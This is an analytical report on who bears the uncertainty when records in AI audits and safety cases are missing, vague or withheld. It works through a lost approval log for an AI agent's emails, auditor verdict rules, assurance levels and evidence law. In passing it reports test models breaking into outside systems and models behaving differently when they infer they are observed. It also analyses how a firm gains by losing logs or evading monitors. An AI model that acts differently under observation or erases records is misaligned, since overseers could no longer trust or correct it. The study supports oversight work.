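# Who bears the burden when AI audit evidence is incomplete: missing, vague and withheld records in third-party audits and safety cases

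## What auditors and safety case reviewers need from the record, and how it falls short

In a third-party audit of an AI system, a body independent of the developer assesses the system or the developer itself. Auditors work largely from records such as logs, test results, written policies and minutes of decisions. The company under audit usually makes and keeps these records, and they are often incomplete. Suppose a firm's AI agent (a language model that acts through software tools) emails documents to people outside the firm, and the firm states that a person approves every external email. An auditor asks for the March approvals, but the firm lost that month's approval log when it moved its files to new storage. The mail server's log survives and shows that the emails went out, but no surviving record shows whether anyone approved them.

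In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) works through a smaller version of this case, with one hour of the log missing, and asks readers to discuss who should bear the uncertainty when a record lacks the relevant information. The auditor still has to write something about March, and in doing so will apply some rule, stated or not, about whether the missing log helps the firm, hurts it or does neither.

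Several parties have a stake in that rule. The developer builds the AI system, and the operator (here, the firm) uses it. Either can be the producer of a record, the party that makes and keeps it. The auditor checks the producer's claims from outside. A safety case reviewer judges whether a developer's written argument that a system is safe is sound. Regulators and customers act on what auditors and reviewers report. The public is affected by the results and usually sees the least evidence.

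### What an audit and a safety case deliver

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes outside audits for the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. An audit would combine verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in a training run, with evaluation, which in an audit measures a system or an organisation against some standard. The auditor's report would give the scope, conclusions and reasoning, and how much confidence a reader should place in them. It would also list whatever the auditor left out and why, including cases where access was denied, but listing a gap does not settle what a reader should infer from it.

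A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer normally writes it, and the reviewer looks for a step that fails. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. It has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks. A safety case can have a gap even when the reviewer has every document. Feakins and colleagues point out that in one published sketch of a safety case for an AI system, the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough.

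Their larger complaint is that safety cases for frontier AI have mostly started at release, arguing that the developer tested the system and found nothing wrong. In aviation, the safety argument follows the design decisions from the start of development until the aircraft leaves service. An AI developer that starts its case at release can cite only those earlier decisions that somebody happened to write down.

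As for what the record should hold, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, sort the material into four groups:

- structural information, such as safety policies and organisation charts
- procedural information, such as internal reports and the designs of controls
- operational information, such as incident records and interviews with staff
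- technical information, such as model evaluations, logs and code

They have audit teams inside the company in mind, but an outsider needs much the same material and starts with far less of it. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators had only an ordinary user's access at the end of 2025. Two leading companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, have since said that they will embed outside evaluators with "employee-like access", according to the Center for AI Safety's October 2026 newsletter, *AISN #83*.

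Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who reports having audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an auditor given a million documents can be as helpless as one given none. He would rather have access to people.

### Five kinds of gap

A record can fall short in five ways. It may be vague, withheld, impossible to check, never made, or lost, like the March log.

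A firm can easily leave details unrecorded while following the rules. Zhao reviews a September 2026 draft internet standard on identity and authorisation for AI agents, which lists seven minimum fields for an audit log. The fields cover the action an agent requested but leave out details such as the recipient. If a firm logs only these fields, its agent's log will show that an email was sent but not to whom.

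Developers' system cards, the documents that accompany a model's release, can be vague. Brundage and colleagues note that some mention outside evaluators without naming them or giving details of their methods. Withheld material exists in a usable form, but the developer keeps it back, as Anthropic would when it redacts proprietary or security-sensitive passages from its embedded evaluators' findings.

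Uncheckable evidence, the least familiar kind, is a complete record that still doesn't let the auditor answer the question. In August 2026 the research group Transluce reported that frontier models behave somewhat differently depending on who they infer the user to be. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer employees of AI companies more cautiously. The written reasoning of older models sometimes showed that they had recognised the person. Transluce's leader, Jacob Steinhardt, told Krywko that this sign is no longer visible in newer models. An auditor can therefore have a complete transcript of a model behaving well and be unable to tell whether it would behave as well with a stranger.

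A single rule for all five kinds of gap would ignore how much they differ in fault. A company withholds a document on purpose, sometimes for good reasons such as privacy law, trade secrets or the risk of helping an attacker. Losing a log is usually careless. A firm that never kept one may have broken no rule, since the EU AI Act's logging duties for high-risk systems apply only from December 2027. Nobody is at fault for a limit in the science of testing models.

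Ranking the gaps by how hard they are to fix gives a different order. A withheld document already exists, so the company can produce it quickly, although disclosure may have drawbacks. An interview may clear up a vague sentence if the person who wrote it still works there. A lost log can't be recovered unless someone else has a copy or a parallel record. If nobody recorded an event, the company can start recording similar events but can do little about the one it missed. Evidence that nobody can check may need years of research before anyone can.

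Gaps in the record also differ in what they suggest about the missing fact. Withholding is distinctive because the company knows what the document contains. It would probably share the document if the contents were favorable and harmless to disclose, so a refusal is some evidence that they are unfavorable. That evidence is weaker if the company would have refused regardless of the contents, for example under a blanket rule on security material. A storage failure that destroyed every log for March reveals almost nothing about the approvals, though an auditor would be suspicious if only the logs for the disputed hour were lost. A firm's decision years ago not to log email recipients is poor evidence about any one email, because the firm made it before the emails were sent.

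Auditors often cannot tell which kind of incomplete record they have, which makes it difficult to treat the kinds differently. Zhao gives the example of an agent whose signed log lists three emails while the mail gateway shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route its log does not cover, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. A company that wants to hide a document can also report it lost.

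### Three burdens and three defaults

People who argue that developers should bear "the burden" may mean any of three things. The burden of production is the duty to supply evidence on a point. The burden of persuasion is the risk of losing the point if the evidence leaves it unsettled. The financial burden is the cost of logging, storage and the auditor's time.

The duty to produce records, the risk of losing a point that the records leave open, and the cost of the audit can fall on different parties. The firm in the email case might meet its duty of production by handing over everything it still has, and the March question could still be open. Someone then loses the point, though not necessarily the firm. At the higher levels of audit that Brundage and colleagues describe, the company would have to open all its records, but someone else would have to pay the auditor.

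When the record does not settle the question, a reviewer must draw a default inference. This inference is a matter of persuasion, and there are three candidates for it.

An auditor can resolve a gap in the record in the firm's favor by accepting its statement unless something contradicts it. Under this rule, the March emails pass. The lightest audits in the frontier proposal work in a similar way, with auditors taking company statements "largely at face value".

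A gap in the record can count against the producer, so that emails without proof of approval are treated as unapproved. Brundage and colleagues recommend something similar when a company refuses access without adequate justification. They write that auditors should then draw an adverse inference, as they say auditors in other fields already do.

The auditor can also report no verdict. For the lost log, Zhao has the auditor classify the email's status as undecidable, name the record that would have settled it, and report the loss as a separate finding about record-keeping. Reporting a violation would be an error because the email may have been approved even though the record shows no approval.

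The last two positions are compatible, since one concerns a refusal and the other an accident. Even with an open verdict, the firm's client has to decide whether to let the agent handle its documents in April.

### The auditors due by 31 December 2026

On 3 December 2026 the White House announced that six companies would each hire an external auditor by 31 December to monitor model safety. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* names them as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. By the same date, each company is also to form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have an independent board committee review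 compliance by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The deadlines put into effect an accord that the companies signed with President Trump in September. In the preceding months, models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic had got into other organisations' computer systems, and some of those organisations never noticed, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. Victims' records therefore have gaps too. The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties, and the companies need not publish what their auditors find. It also sets no detailed standards for what an auditor must test, according to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. Krywko found in September that the field had no such standard of its own.

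Brundage and colleagues propose third-party audits that cover four categories of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended system behaviour, theft of or tampering with models and data, and harms that arise from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. Auditors would look at models and the software around them, at computing hardware and how the company uses it, and at how the company makes decisions. They would examine the whole company because an accurate audit of one product can still mislead. For example, a developer may tightly control its public chatbot while running a riskier model internally that the auditor never examines.

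How far an auditor looks depends on the level of assurance, and the paper proposes four. The costs are loose estimates.

| AI Assurance Level (AAL) | Length and rough cost | What the auditor takes on trust | What the audit can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Most of the company's own statements | Undisclosed systems; practice that departs from the documents; any deliberate concealment |
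| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion; compromised hardware |
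| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Very little, chiefly the soundness of well-studied cryptography | Wholly new methods of evasion |

The column on trust lists the default assumptions an auditor agrees to make where the record is incomplete. At AAL-1 and AAL-2, these assumptions favour the company. That is reasonable for a cheap audit of a low-risk system, provided that readers know about it, but it becomes less reasonable as the stakes rise. Even at the higher levels, auditors face what the paper calls the completeness problem. They have to be confident that nothing important is missing, and an act as small as carrying a model out of a data centre on a USB stick can matter a great deal.

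Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they judged the two higher levels not yet feasible, so the first audits under the accord will probably be at the lower levels, where a determined company could still deceive its auditor. With no common standard, how gaps are treated will depend on each company's contract with its auditor, and these contracts have so far been custom and mostly confidential. Unless the auditor's report states its level of assurance, an outsider reading a favourable conclusion may be unable to tell whether the auditor saw the logs or relied on the company's account of them.

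## How a claim is made checkable, and why some verdicts must stay open

The statement "a person approves every external email" is too loose to audit. It gives no period, it leaves open what counts as approval, and it does not identify the records that would prove it. Zhao calls a claim about an AI agent auditable when it specifies four things:

- the policy that the agent's actions had to meet, including the version
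- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records needed to settle the claim, which the auditor must be able to obtain from named writers
- the decision rule that turns those records into a verdict

The operator and the auditor have to agree on all four before anyone reads a record. Otherwise, an operator who found an awkward email in the log could decide that the policy had never applied to it, or an auditor could interpret the policy more broadly to include it. The idea comes from professional assurance work, where a practitioner following the international standard ISAE 3000 checks before accepting a job whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable. A claim such as "our agent is safe" fails the definition, whatever records the firm holds.

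The worked example replaces the firm's statement with a narrower claim, that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address in March 2026 met version 3 of a policy, P-7. The policy requires each such email to be covered by a grant, a permission issued by the firm's authorization server. The grant must name the recipient and the attachment, and a signed-in person must approve it before the email goes out. One grant can list several documents for the same recipient, so nobody has to approve emails one by one. The new claim leaves out emails without attachments and every month except March, so a verdict of "supported" would not prove the firm's original statement.

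Three verdicts are possible. The claim is *contradicted* if the records show that at least one email in scope broke the policy. It is *supported* if every email in scope complied and there is evidence that the records captured them all. In every other case it is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the missing record. The third verdict has a precedent in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (2011), which marked each fact in a log as true, false or unknown because real logs are often incomplete.

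### The email case in five states of evidence

Zhao follows the March claim through five states of evidence, A to E. The records are teaching material and no agent ever ran, so the case illustrates the rule but can't be used to estimate how often real firms end up in each state.

In state A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which consists of the list of tools it may call and the settings of its approval step. The configuration shows that the agent was able to email any address, although its task involved one outside lawyer. It does not show what the agent sent, so the March claim is undecidable.

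In state B, the auditor has three logs for email tx-19, and they agree. The agent's log names a grant. The authorization server's log shows that a user approved that grant at 10:02:11 for the same recipient and file, and the mail gateway's log shows the delivery four seconds later. This email complied with P-7. The March claim remains open because the auditor has not yet matched all the other deliveries to grants.

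State C contains a violation because email tx-23 went to a press address without a grant. The agent's log lists no grant, and the server's log, which is complete for the whole period in which someone could have issued one, contains none that covers the email. One such email is enough to contradict the March claim. The agent's chat interface recorded a confirmation under the user's account, and the user may well have meant to send the email, but P-7 requires a grant from the server, not a confirmation in the agent's own interface.

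State D covers the lost hour of the server's log. The agent's entry for an email from that hour, tx-31, names no grant and lacks the identifier that would link it to entries in other logs. As in state C, no surviving record contains a grant. But in state C the server's log would have contained a grant if there had been one. In state D the record of a grant may have been lost with the rest of that hour, so the email is undecidable.

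In state E, the signed log lists one email fewer than the gateway. This resembles state C because the server has no grant for the extra email, but the claim covers only emails that the agent sent. The extra email therefore stays undecidable until another record, such as a gateway entry that identifies the sending program, shows who sent it.

The verdict on tx-31 is the hardest to accept because the surviving evidence suggests a violation. The agent's entry for the approved email listed its grant, while the entries for the unapproved email and tx-31 list none. But the tx-31 entry also lacks its identifier, so it may simply be defective. Suggestive evidence like this doesn't affect the verdict, because the rule bases it only on what the records establish.

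The loss of the log remains a separate record-keeping finding. EU law makes a similar distinction for official decisions. According to *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026), the Court of Justice treats a missing or inadequate statement of reasons as a procedural defect, separate from whether the decision was lawful in substance.

A record-keeping finding needs its own standard, since P-7 does not cover storage. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for finding gaps in compliance with the EU AI Act, treats retention as a separate gap and compares a firm's stated retention period with the Act's six-month minimum. That check would miss the lost hour, because a firm can promise to keep its logs for a year and still lose some in a move. To catch the loss, the auditor would have to test a second claim, for instance that the server's log for March is complete. The missing hour disproves that claim,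 even though the verdict on the email stays open.

### The same-records lemma

Zhao proves that no auditor, however clever, could settle tx-31 from the same records without risking a false verdict. A decision rule is sound if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one. The argument uses two possible histories of March, or worlds. In world 1, the agent sends emails *a* and *b*, both with valid grants. In world 2, it also sends *c* without a grant and leaves *c* out of its log.

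For tx-31, the two possible worlds differ in whether the server issued a grant during the lost hour. An auditor who has only the agent's log sees the same entries in both worlds, so any rule applied to those entries must return the same verdict. "Supported" would be false in world 2, where the claim fails, and "contradicted" would be false in world 1, where it holds, so the verdict must be "undecidable". In general, let R(w) be the records in world w. If R(w₁) = R(w₂), and the claim holds in w₁ but fails in w₂, then every sound rule returns "undecidable" on those records.

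A record can easily look complete when it isn't. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran SWE-agent, a widely used program for driving coding agents, as released. In 19 of 28 runs with one vendor's model, SWE-agent saved a record that omitted tool calls the model had made. Each record looked complete, and the researchers noticed the gaps only because they had kept their own second record.

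The lemma concerns rules that must never be wrong. An insurer setting a premium can tolerate some errors, so it may reasonably act on the view that tx-31 was probably a violation. But the lemma rules out claiming that the records prove the violation.

This also makes a claim harder to support than to contradict. Suppose the agent sent 400 emails in March. Proof that one of them had no grant contradicts the claim, whether or not records of the other 399 survive. To support the claim, the auditor needs a grant for each of the 400 and evidence that the agent sent no others. No sound rule can return "supported" if the agent could have sent another email without a grant and left no trace in any record outside its operators' control.

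The asymmetry is smaller than it looks when the violation consists of something that did not happen. The auditor can prove that tx-23 had no grant only because the server's log is complete. A "contradicted" verdict therefore depends on a complete record of approvals, just as a "supported" verdict depends on a complete record of emails. If P-7 had simply banned emails to the press, the delivery record would have been enough. In the example, the firm's own departments keep both logs, so if the firm loses its approval log, the auditor loses the record that could have proved a violation.

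### Fields that nobody recorded

An intact log can still leave a verdict open. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), the framework that Zhao extends, sets out five questions that an audit of an agent has to answer: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. An agent's record can fail on any one of these questions while doing well on the rest.

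Their verdict on a single action is comply, violate or undecidable. They prove that a policy is undecidable if it depends on a field that no relevant entry contains, however many events the log holds. For example, a firm that logs every call its agent makes to a database, but not the queries or the results, cannot reconstruct any of those calls.

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) reaches a similar result for legal questions, such as whether a human was able to intervene. A log may show that an action ran, when it ran and that the agent had permission, but not whether anyone had the authority and time to stop it. Such a log can raise a suspicion but is not enough to establish a finding. Janssen has designed a test in which three panels of experts would answer the same questions from different kinds of record, but had no results to report in July 2026.

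An auditor may be able to recover some missing information about which agent wrote a text. Nian and colleagues tested a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's text, so that someone with the key can later identify which agent wrote each passage. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed 82 to 87 percent of tokens (the small units of text that a model produces) to the right agent. In a harder test, with all agent identifiers removed, it identified the agent in 21 to 25 percent of cases, compared with about 4 percent at best for other methods. The method would not settle tx-31, because it cannot show whether a person approved the text.

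Recording the information in the first place is easier. A firewall from the same group intercepts an agent's tool calls, checks them against policy and writes a signed record of each. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. The group also proposes an "Auditability Card", on which developers would disclose in advance what their systems record and what happens when logs are missing. When the firewall's logs are missing, it has no built-in way to recover them and depends on outside evidence. The evidence for both the recovery method and the firewall comes from the researchers' own tests.

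### Who bears the uncertainty when a record is silent

Other work has had to answer in practice the question that Zhao leaves to readers, and the answers conflict.

*EIO-Agents* (2026), a scheme for evaluating agents, puts the burden on the evaluator. It leaves unresolved claims unscored and records incomplete evidence as a failure of the evaluation, not of the agent. This makes sense in a test environment, where the evaluator usually sets up the logging, but if the agent's operator kept the logs, the rule excuses the operator for losing them.

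*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), a method for grading agents' work, puts the burden of proof on the agent. If the evidence cannot settle whether the agent met a criterion, the agent gets no credit for it, just as if it had failed. The grader flags the missing evidence and is supposed to cite proof before reporting an actual failure, but the total score does not distinguish between the two.

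*Operational Identity* (2026) gives an undecided audit the same standing as no audit. The operator cannot cite the result in support of a claim, but it does not count as a failure either. The paper treats undecided audits this way because privacy rules, trade secrets and limits on access often prevent a decision, and if auditors listed those cases with the passes, a system that nobody could examine would look like one that had passed. Of these answers, this one fits the lemma best because it adds nothing to what the records establish.

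*Abducing Compliance of Incomplete Event Logs* (2016) calls an incomplete record "conditionally" compliant if some way of filling in the missing part would make it conform. For tx-31, the verdict would be "compliant, provided that the server issued a grant in the lost hour". This is more informative than "undecidable" because it states what the verdict depends on. But an auditor could just as truthfully write "in violation, unless the server issued a grant", which would give readers a quite different impression of the firm.

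The burden can also be temporary. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system for networks of computers whose owners may not trust one another. One machine "exposes" another only if it has proof of misbehaviour. A machine that fails to acknowledge a message is "suspected", because the network may have delayed the message. The other machines can refuse to deal with it until it responds, and a response clears it. The same approach would suit a withheld document, since the company can end the suspicion by handing it over. A company that has lost the document cannot do this and would stay under suspicion indefinitely.

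A missing record can reasonably count as a violation when keeping the record is part of the job. *Assurance-Scoped Reliability for Agentic Networks* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reserves resources in another party's domain and then changes its plan. The operator must know whether the agent released the old reservation, and without a record nobody can safely finish the work. P-7 requires a person to approve each email. If it had also required the firm to keep proof of each approval, losing the log would itself have violated the policy. Whoever drafts a policy can therefore decide in advance who bears the burden when a record is missing.

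### Whether losing the log pays

The main worry about open verdicts is that they reward firms that have something to hide. For example, if the agent's log names no grant for an email, the verdict depends entirely on the server's log.

| What happened | The firm keeps the server's log | The firm loses the server's log |
|---|---|---|
| A person approved the email | The email complied | Undecidable, plus a record-keeping finding |
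| Nobody approved the email | Violation, and the March claim is contradicted | Undecidable, plus a record-keeping finding |

Without the log, a firm that obtained the approval loses a clean result, but a firm that skipped it is better off unless the open verdict and the record-keeping finding together hurt it as much as a finding of violation would have.

A firm loses V if a violation is proven, U if the verdict stays open, and K if there is a record-keeping finding against it. A firm that knows of a violation gains from losing the log whenever U + K is less than V. A firm that does not yet know, and puts the probability of a violation at p, gains only if U + K is less than pV. If V is 100 and U + K is 20, a firm that puts the probability at 5 percent does better to keep its log, since its expected loss is 5 rather than 20. Once it discovers a violation, it does better to lose the log, which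 reduces its loss from 100 to 20.

So "undecidable" can leave a producer better off than an honest but unfavorable record would. The separate record-keeping finding reduces this gain, but Zhao attaches no penalty to it, and the value of U depends on whether clients and regulators treat an open verdict as a pass or a fail. The firm may also need to lose only a small part of its records. A person can approve a grant well before the email goes out, so a one-hour gap in the server's log may stop the auditor from proving a violation for several emails.

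### Making an erasure visible

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes a system for working out which members of a group of AI agents, robots and people contributed to an accident. The system is meant to stop anyone from gaining by erasing evidence unnoticed. Each member signs its messages and cites the earlier messages it is acting on. The system seals the messages in batches by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of each batch. If someone later deletes a sealed message, the fingerprint survives, and the auditor can see that a message is missing and who wrote it.

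The system reports each party's responsibility as a range, from the lowest to the highest value allowed by any consistent way of filling the gaps in the record. Suppose two controllers each order a robot to speed up, and either order alone would have caused the accident. With a full record, each controller's responsibility is 1/2. If someone deletes the second controller's order from the record, the auditor has to allow for the possibility that the second controller played no part. The first controller's range is then 1/2 to 1, and the second's is 0 to 1/2.

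Du and Chen prove a general version of this, which they call "no silent exoneration". Erasing evidence can lower the bottom of a culprit's range, but the top never falls below the original level. The erasure can therefore make the verdict uncertain, but it can't certify the culprit as innocent. The uncertainty is marked with the name of whoever wrote the missing message.

Whoever deleted the message may still benefit. A reader who gives people the benefit of the doubt looks at the bottom of the range, which for the second controller has fallen from 1/2 to 0. The first controller, who may have deleted nothing, could now be solely responsible. The missing message also carries its author's name, though someone else may have deleted it.

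In 450 deletion tests, the range always contained the true value and the system flagged every deletion. But these results come from simulation, and Du and Chen have not yet tried the system on physical robots or in commercial use. The guarantee also covers only messages the system had already sealed. When Du and Chen moved 31 percent of the coordination between agents off the recorded channel, the auditor could no longer see 0.157 of the responsibility.

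A seal cannot protect a record that nobody made, and a firm that did nothing wrong may need that record as much as anyone. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) describes tests of an AI agent working for a small licensed firm. In the runs without controls, the agent's queries left no record. The agent assembled and then discarded 219 ineligible contacts, and the only trace of this was a transcript that nobody kept. If a regulator had asked what the agent did last quarter, the firm could have produced only a folder of sent emails.

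## How audit evidence differs from commercial records

Courts and financial auditors have long relied on records that a business writes about itself. A company can use its own ledger as evidence in its favor in a lawsuit, and an auditor will accept most of its invoices without checking with the suppliers. Whether an AI developer's logs and test reports should get the same treatment depends on why people trust commercial records and how many of those reasons apply to AI.

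### Why people trust a ledger

Suppose a shop buys €500 of paper. A clerk enters the purchase in the shop's ledger the same day, as with every purchase. The shop uses the ledger to pay its bills and order stock, so a wrong entry soon costs it money. The supplier keeps its own copy of the invoice, and the shop's bank lists the payment on a statement that neither company writes. To fake the purchase convincingly, the shop would have to get help from the supplier and the bank or forge their records.

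Double-entry bookkeeping adds an internal check. The clerk records the purchase twice, once as €500 more of paper and once as €500 less in the bank. If one entry is missing, the totals no longer agree. But if the clerk leaves out the whole purchase, the books still balance. Finding such an omission generally requires comparing the books with records that other people hold, such as the supplier's invoice or the bank statement.

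### When a court accepts a company's own records

American courts normally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers to prove that its contents are true. A ledger is hearsay, but Rule 803(6) of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception for business records. Under the rule (U.S. Code, 2021), the information must come from someone with knowledge, and someone must have made the record at or near the time of the event. The business must also have kept the record in the course of a regular activity and made such records as a regular practice. A witness or a certificate must establish these conditions. The judge then admits the record unless the opponent shows that its source or preparation makes it untrustworthy.

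The exception therefore also allocates a burden. Once a company has shown that it keeps such records routinely, the other side has to show that something is wrong with them. The drafters' notes justify this by citing systematic checking, the habits of precision formed by regular work, the business's own reliance on the records and employees' duty to keep them accurate.

Not everything a company writes down has these qualities. In *Palmer v. Hoffman*, decided in 1943, the defendants in a case about a railroad crossing collision offered an accident report by the train's engineer, who had since died. The Supreme Court upheld its exclusion because the report's purpose was litigation, not running a railroad. The lower court had gone further, calling the engineer's statement "dripping with motivations to misrepresent". A dissenting judge there objected that such a test would exclude almost any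 grocer's account book. Under the drafters' compromise, a self-serving motive does not automatically exclude a record, but a judge can exclude one whose circumstances suggest that it is untrustworthy.

Who offers the record can also matter. The drafters cite one case in which a court refused a doctor's report on an injured person because the side offering it had commissioned it, and another in which a court admitted such a report when the opposing side offered it. Some courts have been more willing to accept accident reports that a statute requires, since the company did not write them for the later lawsuit. A legal duty to keep AI logs might likewise make courts more willing to accept them.

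Rule 803(7) lets a party use the absence of an entry to prove that something did not happen, provided that the business regularly recorded events of that kind and the opponent does not show a reason to distrust the records. *§ 33.11 Absence Of Business Records*, a legal text, gives the example of a stolen rental car. To prove that no customer had rented it, the prosecution can call a witness who searched the rental company's computer and found no rental for that period. This inference depends on the company having recorded any rental and kept the record, so it would fail if the company had lost that week's file. Similarly, a missing grant proved a violation in the email case only where the server's log was complete.

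An agent's log does not fit these rules well. The drafters' definition of a record covers computer storage, but a program writes the log, so there may be no person "with knowledge" behind an entry. In December 2025, a separate proposed Rule 707 on machine-generated evidence was out for public comment (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2025). By May 2026, the comments had prompted revisions to a related proposal on deepfakes (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026).

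### What a financial auditor checks

Admission only puts a record before a judge or jury, who may still disbelieve it. A financial auditor has to decide how much to believe. *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500* (2023), the Irish Auditing and Accounting Supervisory Authority (IAASA) version of the international standard ISA 500, requires evidence that is both sufficient and appropriate. Sufficiency is the quantity of evidence, and appropriateness is its quality, meaning how relevant and reliable it is. A riskier account calls for more evidence, and better evidence reduces the amount needed, but a larger amount may not make up for poor quality. For example, if an AI developer hands over a million log entries from one program, the number of entries may not make up for that program being unreliable.

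Auditors prefer evidence from outside the company. A study guide, PakAccountants' *ISA 500*, lists the usual rules of thumb: evidence is more reliable if it comes from an independent source, if it was prepared under good controls, if the auditor obtained it directly and if it is in writing. Evidence from different sources is also more persuasive when it agrees than the same items would be separately. When auditors use information that the company produced, they must judge whether it is reliable and detailed enough, testing its accuracy and completeness where necessary.

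An outside source may lack independence. Under ISA 500, a firm that publishes property prices for anyone to use is an "external information source". If a company hires the same firm to value its own buildings, the firm becomes "management's expert", and the auditor has to assess its competence and objectivity before relying on its work. By analogy, a laboratory that a developer pays to test a model is closer to management's expert than to an external information source. Its report may still be good evidence, but the auditor has to examine who chose the tests and what the laboratory had access to.

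Another standard, ISA 315, distinguishes *occurrence*, which means that every recorded event happened, from *completeness*, which means that every event was recorded. Auditors test occurrence by picking a sale from the ledger and looking for its delivery note. They test completeness in the opposite direction, starting with delivery notes or customer confirmations and looking for each sale in the ledger. Checking more ledger entries cannot reveal a sale that was never entered. Similarly, an AI auditor who samples transcripts from a developer's archive cannot find transcripts missing from that archive, however large the sample.

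Management also signs letters, called written representations, confirming for example that it has recorded every transaction and given the auditor all relevant information. ISA 580 requires auditors to obtain these letters, but they are not sufficient evidence on their own of anything they cover. A dishonest manager would sign the same letter as an honest one. IAASA applies similar reasoning to interviews, which may reveal a misstatement but ordinarily cannot establish that there are no misstatements or that a control works. A refusal to sign a letter, however, is itself audit evidence.

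ISA 500 is under revision. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, or IAASB (2026), published a new draft on 5 August 2026, after an earlier one in 2022, and is taking comments until 15 December. IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) gives the last quarter of 2027 as the target for a final version, so the existing text still applies. The new draft updates the definition of audit evidence for digital information and strengthens the requirements for judging reliability. But the board chose general principles over rules for particular technologies, so the revised standard is unlikely to give auditors of AI systems detailed instructions.

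### AI records beside a bank statement

AI records differ from one another as much as they differ from commercial records. The table compares their usual features, though a particular firm's records may be better or worse.

| Record | Who writes it | Why they make it | Who holds a matching record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank statement | The bank | To run the account | The customer, in its own books |
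| Supplier's invoice | The supplier | To get paid | The buyer |
| Agent log | The software that runs the agent | To find faults and monitor the agent | Usually nobody |
| Evaluation report | The developer, or a tester it hires | To guide a release decision, or to persuade a reviewer | Nobody, though an outsider with access can repeat the tests |
| System card | The developer | To describe a model to the public | Nobody |
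| Staff survey | The developer, from employees' answers | To inform an assessment of the model | Nobody |
| Mail gateway log | The firm's IT department | To deliver and trace email | The recipients' mail servers |
| Model provider's usage record | The provider | To run the service and bill for it | The customer, if it logs its calls |

Agent logs come closest to routine commercial records, because the software writes each entry as the agent acts, not in preparation for a lawsuit. But most have no matching record kept by another party. Dai and colleagues examined sixteen frameworks for building agents, and in all of them only the harness, the program that drives the agent and calls tools for it, wrote the records. Three frameworks kept a log that the harness could add to but not rewrite, but none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness.

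An agent log also mixes observations with hearsay. In one leading case, a New York court excluded a police report because it repeated the account of a bystander who, unlike the officer, had no duty to be accurate. The officer's careful note-taking could not make that account reliable. Similarly, a harness may accurately record its agent's statement that all the tests passed, but the record proves only that the agent made the statement.

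Readers don't distinguish an agent's own statements from other evidence very well. Dai and colleagues asked three language models to diagnose coding runs from the records and cite their evidence. The models named the right fault in 74 to 91 percent of runs, but they overestimated the share of their evidence that rested on anything beyond the agent's own words by 18 to 55 percentage points.

The value of an evaluation report depends on why someone wrote it. Results that engineers use every day to choose between versions of a model are like a ledger, because the developer suffers if they are wrong. A report that the same engineers write to convince a reviewer that the model is safe is more like the railroad's accident report. A reviewer who receives only that kind of report has good reason to ask for the everyday results. Evaluations do have one advantage over invoices, since an outsider with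 enough access can rerun a test but can't repeat a past purchase.

A system card summarises what the developer believes about a model, much as an annual report summarises a company's year. An auditor should treat it as a set of claims to test, because citing the card as evidence for its own claims would be circular.

Staff surveys are what financial auditors call inquiry. A developer might ask its researchers how much a model speeds up their work, then use the answers to judge whether the model has reached a dangerous level of ability. Employees may know things that no log contains, but they have an interest in the outcome, and an auditor can rarely check their opinions against other evidence. By the standard of ISA 500, an auditor could rely on a survey alone to raise a concern about a model, but not to dismiss one.

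### Three conditions for records of agents

Zhao sets three conditions that evidence must meet before an auditor can conclude that it supports a claim about an agent. These conditions adapt familiar audit tests to a system that acts on its own and often keeps its own records.

*Coverage by an independent record.* Every action within the claim must be captured in a record that the agent's team does not write. A mail gateway can provide this for email if every message must pass through it. The auditor then compares the two logs in both directions, which tests completeness and occurrence together. An email that appears only at the gateway is missing from the agent's log, and an entry that appears only in the agent's log may describe an email that was never sent. But many of an agent's actions involve no other party that would keep a record. When a shop buys paper, the supplier records the sale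 for its own purposes. When an agent edits a file on its own firm's network, nobody else has a reason to record the edit, so the firm has to set up the second record deliberately.

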